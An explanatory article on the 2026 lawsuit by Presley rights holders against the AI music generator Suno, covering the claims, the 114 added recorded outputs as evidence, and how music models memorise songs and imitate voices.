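# The Elvis Presley lawsuit against Suno and the 114 AI recordings added to it

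## Who is suing Suno over Elvis Presley, and what rights do they claim?

*Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno*, case 3:26-cv-13398, is a lawsuit about AI-generated music in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs claim the commercial rights in Elvis Presley's name, image and voice, and the copyrights in 859 songs. They allege that Suno, whose software produces finished songs on request, copied their songs to build its system and lets users make tracks that imitate Presley's voice. They sued on 6 November 2026. On 13 November they filed an amended complaint that raised the number of Suno recordings in evidence from 50 to 164, according to IBTimes UK's *Elvis Estate Adds 114 AI Music Examples to Suno Lawsuit*.

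A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiffs state what they believe happened, which laws they think the defendant broke and what they want the court to do. No judge has checked any of it at that point. An exhibit is evidence attached to a complaint, and the exhibits that matter here are recordings of outputs, the tracks that Suno's system generated for a user. An amended complaint replaces the first one. Federal procedure lets plaintiffs amend once, early in a case, without asking the judge, so the new filing doesn't indicate how the court views the claims.

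The amendment also changed less than the headlines suggest. The plaintiffs added 114 recordings but left the list of 859 works as it was, and Fox Rothschild's *Suspicious Minds* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, reports that the legal claims stayed the same too. (The details of both complaints given here come from press and law-firm reports of them, not from the court papers.)

### The company

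Suno, a Massachusetts company, generates tracks with instruments and singing from a style description, lyrics, or both, which the user types in. The description can be specific without naming anyone. *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue Suno, testing the ELVIS Act* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives an example from a related lawsuit: "aggressive rap, rapid-fire flow, dark humor, male rapper, horrorcore". Users can also upload audio, and the Presley plaintiffs describe a feature called Voices that lets Pro account holders save a vocal file and reuse it.

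The company raised $400 million in June 2026 and has a valuation of $5.4 billion.

Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are also suing Suno, as are the independent publishers Round Hill Music and Reservoir. Warner Music Group settled its own case in 2025 and signed a licence, and Suno has since made deals with the music companies BMG and Believe. On the day of the Presley filing, the same legal team also sued Suno in the same court on behalf of Eight Mile Style, which controls 269 compositions from Eminem's catalogue (Eminem himself is not a party). The Los Angeles Times takes Suno's $5.4 billion valuation as a sign that legal trouble has not hurt the company, but it also notes that most of the lawsuits came after investors set that valuation in the June funding round.

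### The plaintiffs

The plaintiffs are a mix of companies, trusts and individuals, several of whom have no claim to be Presley heirs. Headlines tend to call them "the Elvis estate", but an estate is what a person leaves at death, which an executor or trustee manages for the heirs. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, uses the phrase in the headline and opening sentence, then more accurately describes the plaintiffs as holders of exclusive rights.

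Elvis Presley Enterprises leads the group suing Suno, together with ABG EPE IP, a company of Authentic Brands Group. Authentic controls much of Presley's name, image and likeness, according to OK!'s *Elvis Presley Music Owners Sue AI Company Anthropic for Copyright Infringement* (2026). The right to control commercial use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice is called the right of publicity. Tennessee treats it as property, so a company can own it. The right lasts after the person's death, and heirs can sell it.

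The other plaintiffs include Raleigh Music Publishing, Abilene Music, trusts associated with the songwriter Luigi Creatore and with the Aberbach family, Jason Simeon Aberbach, and several more individuals. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) describes two groups: the one around Elvis Presley Enterprises, and the "Raleigh plaintiffs", who control hundreds of songs and present three sample outputs of their own. Both groups claim copyrights, and the Presley group also claims rights in his identity. They share lawyers, led by Richard Busch of the firm Adams & Reese.

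### Three rights in one song

"Can't Help Falling in Love" illustrates who owns what. Creatore wrote it with Hugo Peretti and George David Weiss, and Presley recorded it in 1961 for the label RCA Victor.

The composition is the melody and words that the three writers wrote. It has its own copyright, and anyone who wants to release a new version needs a licence for it. The reggae band UB40's 1993 hit version used the composition but no part of Presley's performance.

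A sound recording is one fixed performance of a song, here the take that Presley and his musicians put on tape. It has a copyright separate from the composition's, usually owned by a record label. This copyright stops others from copying the recorded sounds, but US law permits a soundalike, however close, as long as the imitator makes the sounds anew.

State right-of-publicity law covers Presley's voice, but copyright does not, because a voice is not a work that somebody wrote or recorded. For example, an advertiser who hires an Elvis impersonator to sing a new jingle uses no old composition or recording, but may still be liable to whoever owns Presley's publicity rights.

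The plaintiffs claim rights in the composition and the voice, but none of their counts concerns sound recordings. RCA is now a Sony Music label, so Sony would ordinarily be the one to sue over copying of the 1961 tape. Sony is already suing Suno separately, and with Universal it filed a second suit on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 sound recordings, as described in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

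This gap probably matters less for the outputs than it seems to. According to IBTimes UK, the plaintiffs say exhibit A-5 contains all of "Can't Help Falling in Love", including the lyrics, sung by an artificial voice made to sound like Presley's. If that is right, and if the system made new sounds instead of replaying old ones, the track copies the composition and imitates Presley's voice but does not copy the recording. Other exhibits allegedly place his voice on songs that the plaintiffs do not control. For those outputs, the plaintiffs can assert only the claims about his voice and identity, not copyright.

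The gap also matters less for the training claims. An audio file of the 1961 performance contains both the composition and the recording, so anyone who copies the file copies both. The composition's owners can sue over their part without Sony joining the suit.

### The 859 compositions

The 859 works are not only Elvis songs. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, reports that the list includes works controlled by Raleigh and other plaintiffs, among them "Let's Twist Again", a hit for Chubby Checker. Hetzscholdt credits the text of that analysis to ChatGPT-6, which makes it weak evidence, but it fits what So reports about the Raleigh plaintiffs' hundreds of songs and the 859 "combined" works.

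Nor does the list cover everything Presley sang. Of the 114 added recordings, 72 are of Presley songs that fall outside the 859.

It is unclear how many of the 859 Presley recorded. The closest available count comes from another lawsuit, which Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) describes. Many of the same owners sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 23 October 2026 over 274 compositions that Presley recorded, including "Can't Help Falling in Love". If the new list contains those 274 and no other songs he recorded, then he never recorded about two thirds of the list.

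Copyright protects a composition the same way no matter who made it famous, so its owner need not prove anything about Presley to win a copyright claim. But the plaintiffs have different interests. A publisher whose only asset is a Chubby Checker song has no stake in whether Suno can imitate Presley, while proof that Suno copied "Let's Twist Again" doesn't help the owner of the rights to Presley's voice.

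### The five counts

Each count in a complaint is a separate legal claim, which can succeed or fail on its own. The plaintiffs allege that:

1. Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024) by exploiting Presley's identity, distributing simulations of his voice and offering technology that produces them.
2. Suno violated Presley's right of publicity under Tennessee common law, the rules that judges have built up over time as opposed to those the legislature has enacted.
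3. Suno infringed the copyrights in the 859 compositions when it assembled its datasets, trained its models and generated outputs.
4. Suno engaged in circumvention, which means getting past technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption YouTube uses to hinder downloading.
5. Suno removed or altered copyright management information, the credits and ownership details attached to a work.

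The plaintiffs are asking a California court to apply Tennessee law to Suno, a Massachusetts company. They argue that Tennessee law applies because Presley lived at Graceland, in Memphis, when he died in 1977, and because Tennessee has the strongest interest in the outcome. Two of the five counts depend on the court agreeing.

Fox Rothschild regards this as a right of publicity case first and a copyright case second. The complaint does lead with the ELVIS Act, and the right of publicity claims are what is new in it, but the three federal counts account for roughly three quarters of the more than $202 million that the plaintiffs seek.

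Besides damages, the plaintiffs are asking for an injunction against further infringement, a full record of Suno's training data, and the seizure or destruction of unauthorised copies. According to NetNewsLedger's *Elvis Rights Holders and Eminem Publisher Bring New Lawsuits Against Suno* (2026), the last request extends to material that the plaintiffs say may be present in model weights, the numbers adjusted during training and used to generate output. Deleting audio files is easy, but an order covering the weights could force Suno to retrain a model or withdraw it, which might be worse than the damages for a company with one main product.

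### Where the case stands

Suno denies the allegations. In a press statement that VICE's *Elvis Presley Estate Warns 'The Next Elvis Won't Pick up a Guitar'* quotes at length, the company says it exists to help people make original music and does not trade on anyone's name or likeness. It also says that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs, and that outside firms help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics. The plaintiffs reply that their recordings contradict this.

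On 9 November, NetNewsLedger reported that Suno had not yet filed a formal response in court. Defendants usually respond with either an answer, which admits or denies the complaint point by point, or a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a claim early because the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Suno filed a motion to dismiss on 3 November in another voice case, a proposed class action that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians brought in Massachusetts.

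The court has not decided whether Suno is liable. IBTimes UK's report on the amended complaint did not name a judge or give a hearing date. In its 18 November analysis, Fox Rothschild expected the early motions to depend on whether Tennessee law governs the case, whether the ELVIS Act applies to a general-purpose music generator, and whether free speech or federal copyright law defeats the voice claims.

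## What are the 114 added recordings, and what can they prove?

IBTimes UK divides the 114 added recordings, which raised the total from 50 to 164, into two groups. At least 42 involve songs on the plaintiffs' list of 859. The other 72 are outputs of Presley songs not on the list, and the plaintiffs seek no copyright damages for them.

So 63% of the new evidence concerns songs outside the copyright claims. The plaintiffs say they filed it anyway because it shows the breadth of Suno's conduct and supports their argument that the infringement was wilful, meaning that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk.

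The recordings also cover only a small part of the list. If each of the original 50 and the 42 additions copied a different listed song, they would cover 92 works, or about 11%. Medleys could raise that figure a little, and repeats of the same hit would lower it. The plaintiffs need other evidence that Suno copied the remaining 770 or so works.

### The recordings that reports describe

The simplest example is Exhibit A-5, allegedly a complete version of "Can't Help Falling in Love" in a Presley-like voice. Exhibit H-8 allegedly combines seven Presley songs, five on the list and two not on it, so 114 recordings does not mean 114 songs.

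Two of the tracks are titled "He Is Still The King". According to Fox Rothschild, the plaintiffs say that Suno produced both on 7 October 2026 from a prompt that contained only lyrics. In one line the singer compares his rockabilly to Presley's, and the name is written with spaces between the letters. Promiflash's *Wirbel um Elvis' Stimme* (2026), a German celebrity-news report, says that the prompt was four lines long and that nobody has independently confirmed the account. The lyrics are apparently new, so the two tracks are evidence about Presley's voice and not about any of the 859 compositions.

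"Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock", one of the original 50, allegedly had more than 125,000 plays. The plaintiffs also quote a listener's comment on one of the tracks, "I definitely thought Elvis was on this track", as proof that people mistake the imitation for Presley. Another output is labeled as "Made from" a saved Voice titled "Elvis".

### Who made the tracks, and from what?

The press and law-firm accounts don't say who made most of the recordings, but the set appears to include both ordinary users' songs and the plaintiffs' own tests. An ordinary user probably made and published "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock", because it has 125,000 plays, far more than a lawyer's test file would get. "He Is Still The King" looks more like a test, though a fan could also have typed the prompt. The plaintiffs know the date and the whole prompt, the tracks are only a month older than the lawsuit, and the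 spacing in the name seems designed to get past a filter.

What the person typed or uploaded matters more than who it was, because the same output means different things depending on the input:

| What the user supplied | What came out | What the match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only a style description | A known song's words and tune | Both came from the system, which almost certainly had the song in its training data |
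| The song's lyrics | The same words, with the original tune | The user supplied the words, and the tune came from the system |
| A recording of the song | The same words and tune | Perhaps nothing about training, since the system could have reworked the upload |
| A saved vocal file | A voice like the one in the file | The voice may have come from the file |

One example in the record labels' 2024 lawsuit was a near copy of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". According to Engadget's *Record labels sue AI music generators for ‘massive infringement of recorded music’*, the prompt combined a description of 1950s rock and roll with some of Berry's own lyrics. The resemblance that counts is in the music, since it is no surprise that words from the prompt appear in the output.

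The reports don't give the prompt for A-5. If the user typed a style description and got back the whole song, the exhibit is about as strong as evidence of training can be. If the user pasted in the lyrics, it is weaker evidence of training, but it casts doubt on Suno's screening, which would have missed the lyrics to "Can't Help Falling in Love". Suno said in August that it checks uploaded audio and lyrics with the help of Audible Magic and Musixmatch, according to *Пісні, згенеровані в Suno, стане легше розпізнати*, a Ukrainian report from bzh.life.

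The model version is missing too. Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026, and Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reported that the company would retire its earlier models. The October tracks may therefore come from v6, but a track with 125,000 plays could well be older.

The musicians in the Isbell class action have documented their examples better. MusicRadar's *Jason Isbell's Suno class action gathers pace* describes their amended complaint, which gives the version (v6), the exact prompt and the result. Typing "Franz Nicolay", an accordionist's name, produced accordion-led songs. Typing salsa bandleader Willie Colón's name without the accent produced trombone-led salsa, and several of the songs had his name in the lyrics with the accent in place. The accent can't have come from the prompt, so some part of Suno's software must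 have linked the typed name to the real one. Suno will find this small detail hard to explain away. These examples concern names and styles, though, and don't show that anyone's voice was copied.

### Does an output contain a protected song?

This is what recordings prove best. A musicologist or a juror can play A-5 next to the composition and compare the words and the melody, and nobody produces a complete existing song by coincidence. According to So, Suno had recently said that its system does not repeat melodies from other people's songs. One good example would also be enough to refute that general denial.

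But the comparison has to go song by song. Nobody owns the twelve-bar blues, and a track that merely sounds like music from 1956 doesn't copy anything protected by copyright. The title "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" doesn't show whether the track uses the melody or lyrics of "Jailhouse Rock".

A court that finds a copy must also decide whether the user or Suno is responsible for it. Suno has already argued this point in Germany, where the music collecting society GEMA sued it over six well-known songs. *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) and a longer note, both by the international law firm CMS, set out Suno's defence. Suno told the Munich court that the songs were not recognisable in the outputs, and that it was not responsible for the outputs because they came mainly from GEMA's own prompts. The court largely ruled for GEMA on 31 July 2026. That ruling does not bind a Californian judge, and Suno has said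 it may appeal.

The plaintiffs do not have to prove any of this yet, because a judge takes the alleged facts as true on a motion to dismiss. In another copyright case, *Justice v. Suno*, the plaintiffs alleged that some outputs were verbatim or nearly verbatim copies of their songs. The court let the challenged federal claims go forward and dismissed only a claim under Tennessee law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *justice v suno* (2026). The original 50 recordings would therefore probably have been enough for the Presley plaintiffs' copyright claims to survive a motion to dismiss, and the extra 114 are more useful later in the case.

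### Was the song in the training data?

If a user supplies no tune and the output has the tune of "Can't Help Falling in Love", the tune came from the system's data. Generators sometimes store training material closely enough to reproduce it, which engineers call memorisation. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the Munich court found this had happened in Suno's model. CMS notes that nobody in that case disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs, so GEMA did not need the outputs to prove it, but the Presley plaintiffs have 859 works to account for.

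Suno's standard reply to this kind of inference is that countless other recorded versions of the song exist. Law360's *copyright laws nuances pose challenges to ai music suits* reports that the company gave this answer when the labels pointed to "Johnny B. Goode". This is a good argument against a label, which owns one recording and has to show that Suno copied it. The argument is much weaker against the owner of a composition, who can object to the copying of UB40's recording of "Can't Help Falling in Love" as well as Presley's.

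The inference is harder to draw from version 6 (v6) outputs. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 on licensed data from partners, "user data" and accumulated learnings, according to VICE's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*. Clubic's *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes* reports that Universal and Sony allege Suno trained v6 partly on tracks that subscribers had made with its older models. If they are right, a Presley melody could have reached v6 through users' imitations, even if the v6 dataset contained no commercial recording of it. The melody could also have come from a licensed cover version. A v6 output would therefore show that the song reached the model, but not how. An output from an older model would be more direct evidence that the song came from the recordings Suno collected from the internet.

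Some works have no recording in evidence. That doesn't help Suno much, because a model may train on a song and never reproduce it. For these works, the plaintiffs rely on Suno's statement, in its answer to the labels, that it trained on practically every music file of decent quality accessible on the open internet. They argue that this makes it nearly certain that Suno trained on their works.

That one sentence is probably stronger evidence about training than all 114 new recordings, because it covers songs that nobody has tried to extract. But it doesn't list specific files, and the 859 works may include obscure songs that never had a decent recording online. For those, the plaintiffs would need the training records they have asked the court to order Suno to produce.

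### Is the voice recognisably Presley's?

The plaintiffs say that the voice on the recordings is "readily identifiable" as Presley's. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) reports that the complaint describes his "warm velvety resonance" and a technique that shifted within a single song. These descriptions matter less than the audio, which a judge or jury can listen to. Suno made another general denial in its motion in the Isbell case, where it argued that its outputs do not resemble any real artist's voice closely enough for listeners to confuse the two. One exhibit that convincingly sounds like Presley would contradict that claim.

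The listener's comment is weak evidence of confusion. It comes from one person, who may have been joking or may have heard Elvis because the track's title or description mentioned him. The 125,000 plays don't measure confusion either. Many people who click on a track called "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" presumably know that Presley didn't record it and are curious to hear an AI version of him.

A blind test would be better evidence. The plaintiffs could play the added recordings, without titles, to people who know Presley's singing and ask who is singing. They could mix in recordings by human impersonators and ordinary Suno vocals in a 1950s style. If listeners name Presley far more often for the added recordings than for the ordinary Suno vocals, the resemblance is more than period style. The impersonators' results would show how close a deliberate imitation gets.

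What causes the resemblance is a separate question. The plaintiffs allege that Suno's system treats Presley's name as "a retrieval key" for his way of performing, citing "He Is Still The King" as an example. But a rockabilly lyric about a king might well produce a Presley-like baritone even without his name. To find out, someone would have to run the same lyrics many times with the spelled-out name and many times without it. If the voice appeared only with the name, the plaintiffs' theory would look strong. If it appeared either way, that theory would fail, but Suno would hardly be better off, because filtering names would not prevent the imitation.

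The track made from a saved Voice titled "Elvis" is weak evidence of what Suno trained on. The resemblance could have come from the file a user uploaded, whether the singer was Presley, an impersonator or the user. The track is better evidence that Suno offers a tool for reusing a voice and did not stop somebody from labelling one "Elvis".

### 164 out of how many?

The exhibits are a selection, because lawyers file the examples that help their client. No report gives the number of attempts or published tracks they went through to find these.

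Suppose, hypothetically, that the plaintiffs' agents made all the recordings and that 1 generation in 200 resembled Presley. They would have needed about 32,800 attempts to collect 164 exhibits. If 1 in 2 resembled him, they would have needed only about 328. The exhibits would look the same in both cases, even though a system that imitates Presley in half of all attempts is very different from one that does so in 0.5% of them when people are trying hard to make it happen.

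If users made the tracks and the plaintiffs found them by searching, the evidence lacks the size of the collection they searched. A search for "Elvis" will find tracks with "Elvis" in the title, but it won't show how many people asked for 1950s rock and roll and got an anonymous singer.

The rate matters more for some claims than for others. A track that copies a protected song is a copy however many attempts it took to produce. But the plaintiffs also allege, as Fox Rothschild reports, that the primary purpose of Suno's technology is to produce the voices of identifiable people. The 164 recordings are very weak evidence of that without some idea of what the rest of Suno's output sounds like.

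A low rate would not clear Suno, though. At the hypothetical 1 in 200, a million requests would still yield 5,000 imitations.

Suno can best fill this gap, since it presumably keeps records of prompts, uploads, model versions and dates. The plaintiffs can ask for these records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Suno could ask how many of the plaintiffs' own attempts failed. The plaintiffs' lawyers would probably object that this is confidential preparation for the case.

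### Do the recordings show that Suno acted wilfully?

The 72 recordings of unlisted songs are mainly there for this purpose. US evidence rules bar using a defendant's other wrongs to show that it tends to commit such wrongs, but allow them as evidence of narrower points, such as knowledge, intent or the absence of a mistake. Suno could call the reproduction of a single Presley song a glitch, but that explanation is harder to believe when its system has reproduced dozens.

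The number of outputs is evidence about the system, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Suno intended the copying or knew of it. A model trained on a very large collection of music might reproduce many famous songs without anyone choosing that result. Wilfulness, which raises the ceiling on statutory damages, depends on what the people running the company knew and what they did about it.

Dates would help the plaintiffs more than numbers. The labels gave Suno examples of alleged copies in June 2024. Clubic reports that Isbell's lawyers have said users can get past the name filter by putting spaces between the letters of an artist's name. The same trick appears in "He Is Still The King". If the lawyers said so publicly before 7 October, Suno had a specific warning and had not fixed the problem. If "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" got its plays on Suno's own site, an employee could have found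 it with a title search.

Suno can point to its efforts to prevent misuse. The rules it published in August forbid users to recreate existing songs or use a real person's voice without permission, according to bzh.life, and it announced audio watermarks at about the same time. A jury could take these measures as a sign of good faith or of Suno's knowledge of what its users were doing.

### The 108 tracks in the Eminem case

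Six days later, on 19 November, the lawyers also amended the complaint of Eight Mile Style, the publisher of many of Eminem's songs, to add 108 tracks.

Reports disagree about what these tracks are. Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, writes that they are songs that Suno allegedly used for training. mad.tv's *Suno, huli ka! Pinalaki pa ng publishers ni Eminem ang demanda*, a more detailed account in Filipino, calls them AI-generated recordings that involve 26 compositions, among them "Lose Yourself", "Stan" and "Without Me". The second version is almost certainly right, because both reports say the damages sought stayed at about $47.7 million. That figure depends on the number of works in the suit, so it would have risen if the 108 tracks were new songs rather than recordings of songs already in the suit.

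On that reading, the Presley plaintiffs aimed for breadth, with most of their new recordings outside their own list of works. Eight Mile Style instead added about four recordings for each of 26 songs, all of which appear to be among the 269 it is suing over. Several outputs of one song can show that the system reproduces it repeatedly, if the prompts are known, but they don't help with the other 243 compositions.

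A pattern in the recordings could mostly reflect what was typed into Suno, as it would if somebody repeatedly entered the lyrics of "Lose Yourself". Klein thinks the list is long enough to establish a pattern, which an accident could not produce, but the length of the list does not rule out repeated prompting as the cause.

This objection is stronger for Eminem than for Presley. Rap songs depend less on melody, so the case for copying depends more on the lyrics, which users can supply themselves. The publishers allege that some of the new recordings repeat the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" and "The Real Slim Shady" word for word. CBS News' *AI platform reproduced Michigan music publishers' copyrighted works without authorization, lawsuit says* describes a similar example from the original complaint, a track that Suno generated for a user under the title "Lose Yourself by Eminem". Whoever chose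 that title was probably trying to get that song. The verbatim lyrics are strong evidence about the system if the user typed only the title, but mainly evidence about the lyrics filter if the user pasted them in.

Eight Mile Style also says that Suno imitates Eminem's voice, but it makes no separate claim over the voice, so the imitations can only serve as supporting evidence for its copyright claims. Presley's representatives, however, can seek damages for the voice itself.

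The publishers use Suno's own court filings to argue that its safeguards do not work. In the Universal and Sony case, Suno acknowledged on 20 October that users have been able to put artists' names in prompts since January 2026, and said that its software turns the names into descriptions of musical style, according to mad.tv. The acknowledgement revealed little, because Suno had described the same conversion publicly in August, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's November press statement that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names. Suno could reply that the name never reaches the part of the system that makes the music. That defence would not cover "He Is Still The King", because the name was in the lyrics, which the system has to receive in order to sing them.

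On 20 November Judge Beth Labson Freeman referred the Eminem case to Judge Rita F. Lin to decide whether it is related to the music publisher Round Hill's copyright suit against Suno.

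## How could a music generator reproduce a song or a singer's voice?

A music generator computes each track from its weights and what the user supplies, rather than storing songs and playing pieces of them back. Even so, the result can be an existing song sung in a recognisable voice. This can happen in several ways, and a Presley-like track alone isn't enough to tell which of them produced it.

The most detailed public account of how Suno's system might work comes from musicians suing the company. Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth and colleagues (2026) spend about 15 pages of their *Class Action Complaint* on the technology. They concede that public information does not fully reveal Suno's steps, so much of their account describes how engineers generally build such systems.

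### Turning sound into codes

Digital audio is a long list of air-pressure measurements, up to 48,000 for every second of sound. A three-minute song contains 8.64 million of them, far too many for a model to predict one at a time. Engineers therefore begin with a neural codec, a compression program that learns from examples. It has three parts:

- The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers that summarises it.
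- The quantizer replaces that list with a few codes, each of which points to an entry in a fixed table, or codebook.
- The decoder turns the codes back into sound.

The quantizer needs several codes for each slice because it approximates the summary in steps. It picks the entry in the first codebook closest to the summary, calculates the remaining error, picks the closest match for that error in a second codebook, and so on. The musicians compare this to a chessboard in which every square contains a smaller chessboard. With four levels of 64 squares, four small numbers can identify any of 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, positions. The early codes capture the instruments and overall structure, and the later ones add clear words, exact pitch and the finer qualities of a voice.

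According to the musicians' figures, the codec encodes the sound in 150 steps a second, so the three-minute song shrinks to 27,000 steps. To train the codec, engineers run millions of recordings through it, compare each output with the original, and adjust the codec's weights until listeners can hardly tell the two apart.

A codec trained on enough voices can usually handle a new one. Suno's Voices feature presumably relies on this, since it works with recordings that users upload. The musicians therefore overstate the codec's limits when they write that the codes can express a sound only if it was in the training set. The codec's ability to render a Presley-like voice does not show that it ever processed a Presley record.

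### Predicting the codes

The codec only rebuilds what goes into it. New music comes from a second model, which the musicians believe is a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. In training, this model receives the codes of a recording together with some text, such as a description of the style and the lyrics. It estimates the probability of each possible next code:

P(next code | text, all earlier codes)

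The training process then computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The process adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Over millions of recordings, the model learns which sounds tend to follow one another and which sounds go with which words.

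When a user asks for a song, the model calculates these probabilities for the first code and picks a code at random according to them. It adds that code to the sequence and repeats this until the song ends. The decoder then turns the sequence into audio. Because the picks are random, the same prompt gives a different track each time.

### What Suno has disclosed

Suno (2026) admits, in its September answer to the record labels' first lawsuit, that its model is a neural network built by showing it tens of millions of recordings from publicly available sources. It also admits that the model derived "a complex collection of statistical insights" about how those recordings sound, and that there were "additional further technical refinements", which it does not explain.

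That confirms the type of system and the scale of the training, but not the design. The musicians say that the exact details of Suno's codec are not public and point to EnCodec, a codec published by Meta, as a comparable system. This is a reasonable guess because Bark, a generator of speech and other sounds whose code Suno released in 2023, uses transformers to predict EnCodec codes. But Suno has launched many music models since then, and the musicians allege that it trained versions 4.5, 5 and 5.5 from scratch or substantially retrained them, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

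The version history in Suno's answer helps to date one exhibit, A-5. Version 3, from March 2024, made tracks of up to two minutes, and version 3.5, from May 2024, raised the limit to four minutes. Presley's "Can't Help Falling in Love" lasts about three minutes. If A-5 is a complete version of the song at a similar tempo, and the system generated it in a single pass, it probably came from version 3.5 or later.

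The missing facts that matter most for the Presley case are whether Suno trained on Presley's own performances and whether the text paired with them included his name. Suno has not published a list of the recordings it trained on or the text it paired with each one.

### Memorisation

Suno says its model took statistical insights from recordings, and its opponents call this copying. Both descriptions can be true, because the statistical patterns in recorded music include which lyrics nearly always go with which tune. A model that has learned such a pattern precisely enough will produce the tune when a user supplies the lyrics.

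The basic training method does not discourage a model from memorising songs. The penalty is lowest when the model predicts every code of a recording with certainty, so memorising a song reduces the penalty just as learning a style does. Memorisation is limited mainly by space and repetition. Tens of millions of recordings are unlikely to fit into the weights in full detail, and a recording that the model processes once or twice changes the weights very little, much less than one it processes 500 times.

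The same recording of a famous song appears on compilations, remastered albums and soundtracks and in unofficial uploads, and the same composition appears in covers, live versions and karaoke tracks. Developers can remove repeated files before training, and the *Class Action Complaint* mentions this as one use for the artist and album details that scraping software collects. But UB40's "Can't Help Falling in Love" is a different recording from Presley's, so ordinary deduplication would leave both in.

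Those two recordings have different singers, tempos and instruments, but largely the same words and melody. Training on many covers of a song therefore reinforces the composition more than any one performance. A model that has memorised the song can also generate it in a voice that is not on any recording of it.

Copying a recording exactly is much harder, because small uncertainties add up over many steps. Ten seconds of music take 1,500 steps at the rate the musicians give. If we treat each step as one prediction, for simplicity, a model that gives the correct code a probability of 99.9% each time would reproduce the ten seconds exactly in 22% of attempts. At 99%, it would succeed about once in 3.5 million attempts.

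Reproducing a melody takes far less precision than reproducing a recording. An enormous number of code sequences would sound like "Can't Help Falling in Love", in different keys and with different singers, and the model needs to produce only one of them. This helps the Presley plaintiffs, who own compositions, more than it helps the labels, who own recordings.

Supplying lyrics makes reproduction even easier, because the full lyrics of a famous song point to that one song, while a style description such as "slow romantic ballad" fits countless songs. The model will also usually have processed those lyrics with the same tune. That would explain the labels' "Johnny B. Goode" example, in which a user supplied some of Chuck Berry's words and the output almost perfectly recreated the original's chorus, according to Engadget.

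Before the Munich court found memorisation in Suno's model, it ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI was storing and reproducing the lyrics of songs by GEMA's members, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. OpenAI has appealed. GEMA won both cases and has an interest in how people read them, and the OpenAI case concerned text, which is easier to reproduce exactly than audio. Findings about particular songs also don't show how often models memorise music. The six well-known songs in the Suno case were among the most likely to be memorised, while the 859 works probably include many that few people ever covered.

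In its September answer, Suno denies that similarities between its outputs and the labels' recordings show that it trained on those recordings. Neither this denial nor its reply about "Johnny B. Goode" rules out that the model memorised a song from another recording of it.

### Three ways to get a Presley-like voice

A model can learn to imitate a singer without memorising any single recording. If it trains on hundreds of tracks that share a timbre, a vibrato and a way of sliding into notes, it can learn that combination and apply it to words the singer never sang. Isbell and the other musicians similarly argue that the model's weights capture more about him than any one of his recordings could.

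Suno probably trained its older models on Presley's own performances. In an earlier court filing, Suno conceded that its training data "presumably included" recordings that the suing labels own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. One of those labels is Sony, whose catalogue includes Presley's RCA recordings.

Version 6 is a harder case. Jack Brody of Suno said that its training data excludes material from Universal and Sony, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. If so, Presley's RCA recordings should not be in it. But Suno also trained v6 on "creations and preference signals from our community", according to a company statement in Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Preference signals indicate which tracks users liked, and creations presumably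 include tracks users made with the older models.

So an imitation of Presley's voice could have reached v6 by the same route as a melody. Suno has said that the preference signals excluded audio uploaded by users, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes*. That would keep out an uploaded Presley record, but not necessarily a Presley imitation that Suno's software had generated. Elvis impersonators are another possible source, since licensed catalogues may well contain tribute albums.

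**The user supplied the voice.** Suno says its Voices feature uses an uploaded sample to influence how a user's songs sound. Such systems typically convert the sample into codes or a numerical summary, which the model receives along with the text. Suno requires the uploader to consent to the processing of voice data that may count as biometric information, but this does little to protect someone whose voice is uploaded by another person.

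Users can also save the vocals of a track that Suno has generated. In an example from the *Class Action Complaint*, typing the name of the country trio The Chicks produced "Feather Count", a song with layered female harmonies. Someone working for the plaintiffs then saved its vocals as a Voice and added the words of an old Ford jingle. Suno returned two versions of the jingle in the same style, 24 and 22 seconds long.

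The Presley exhibit labelled as made from a Voice called "Elvis" may not have involved an upload. If the saved file was the vocal from an earlier Suno track, the model produced the imitation and the Voices feature only made it reusable.

Suno's Covers feature, which makes a new version of existing audio, could also be used to reproduce whole songs. A user who uploads a Presley recording supplies the melody, the words and the voice. Suno says its guardrails are designed to prevent people from uploading audio they don't have the rights to.

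**The resemblance may come from the listener.** The model may have produced an ordinary rockabilly baritone with some echo, which people hear as Presley because the title mentions Elvis or the lyrics mention the king of rock and roll. Presley was the most famous singer in this style, and many others imitated him, so even a generic version tends to remind people of him.

The three explanations can overlap. A user could upload an impersonator's voice to a model trained on Presley's recordings and put "Elvis" in the title.

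### How to tell them apart

The blind listening test proposed earlier would remove the influence of titles. Lyrics can also suggest Elvis to listeners, so a careful test would use tracks whose words have nothing to do with him. But listeners can't tell by ear whether a voice came from the training data or from an upload.

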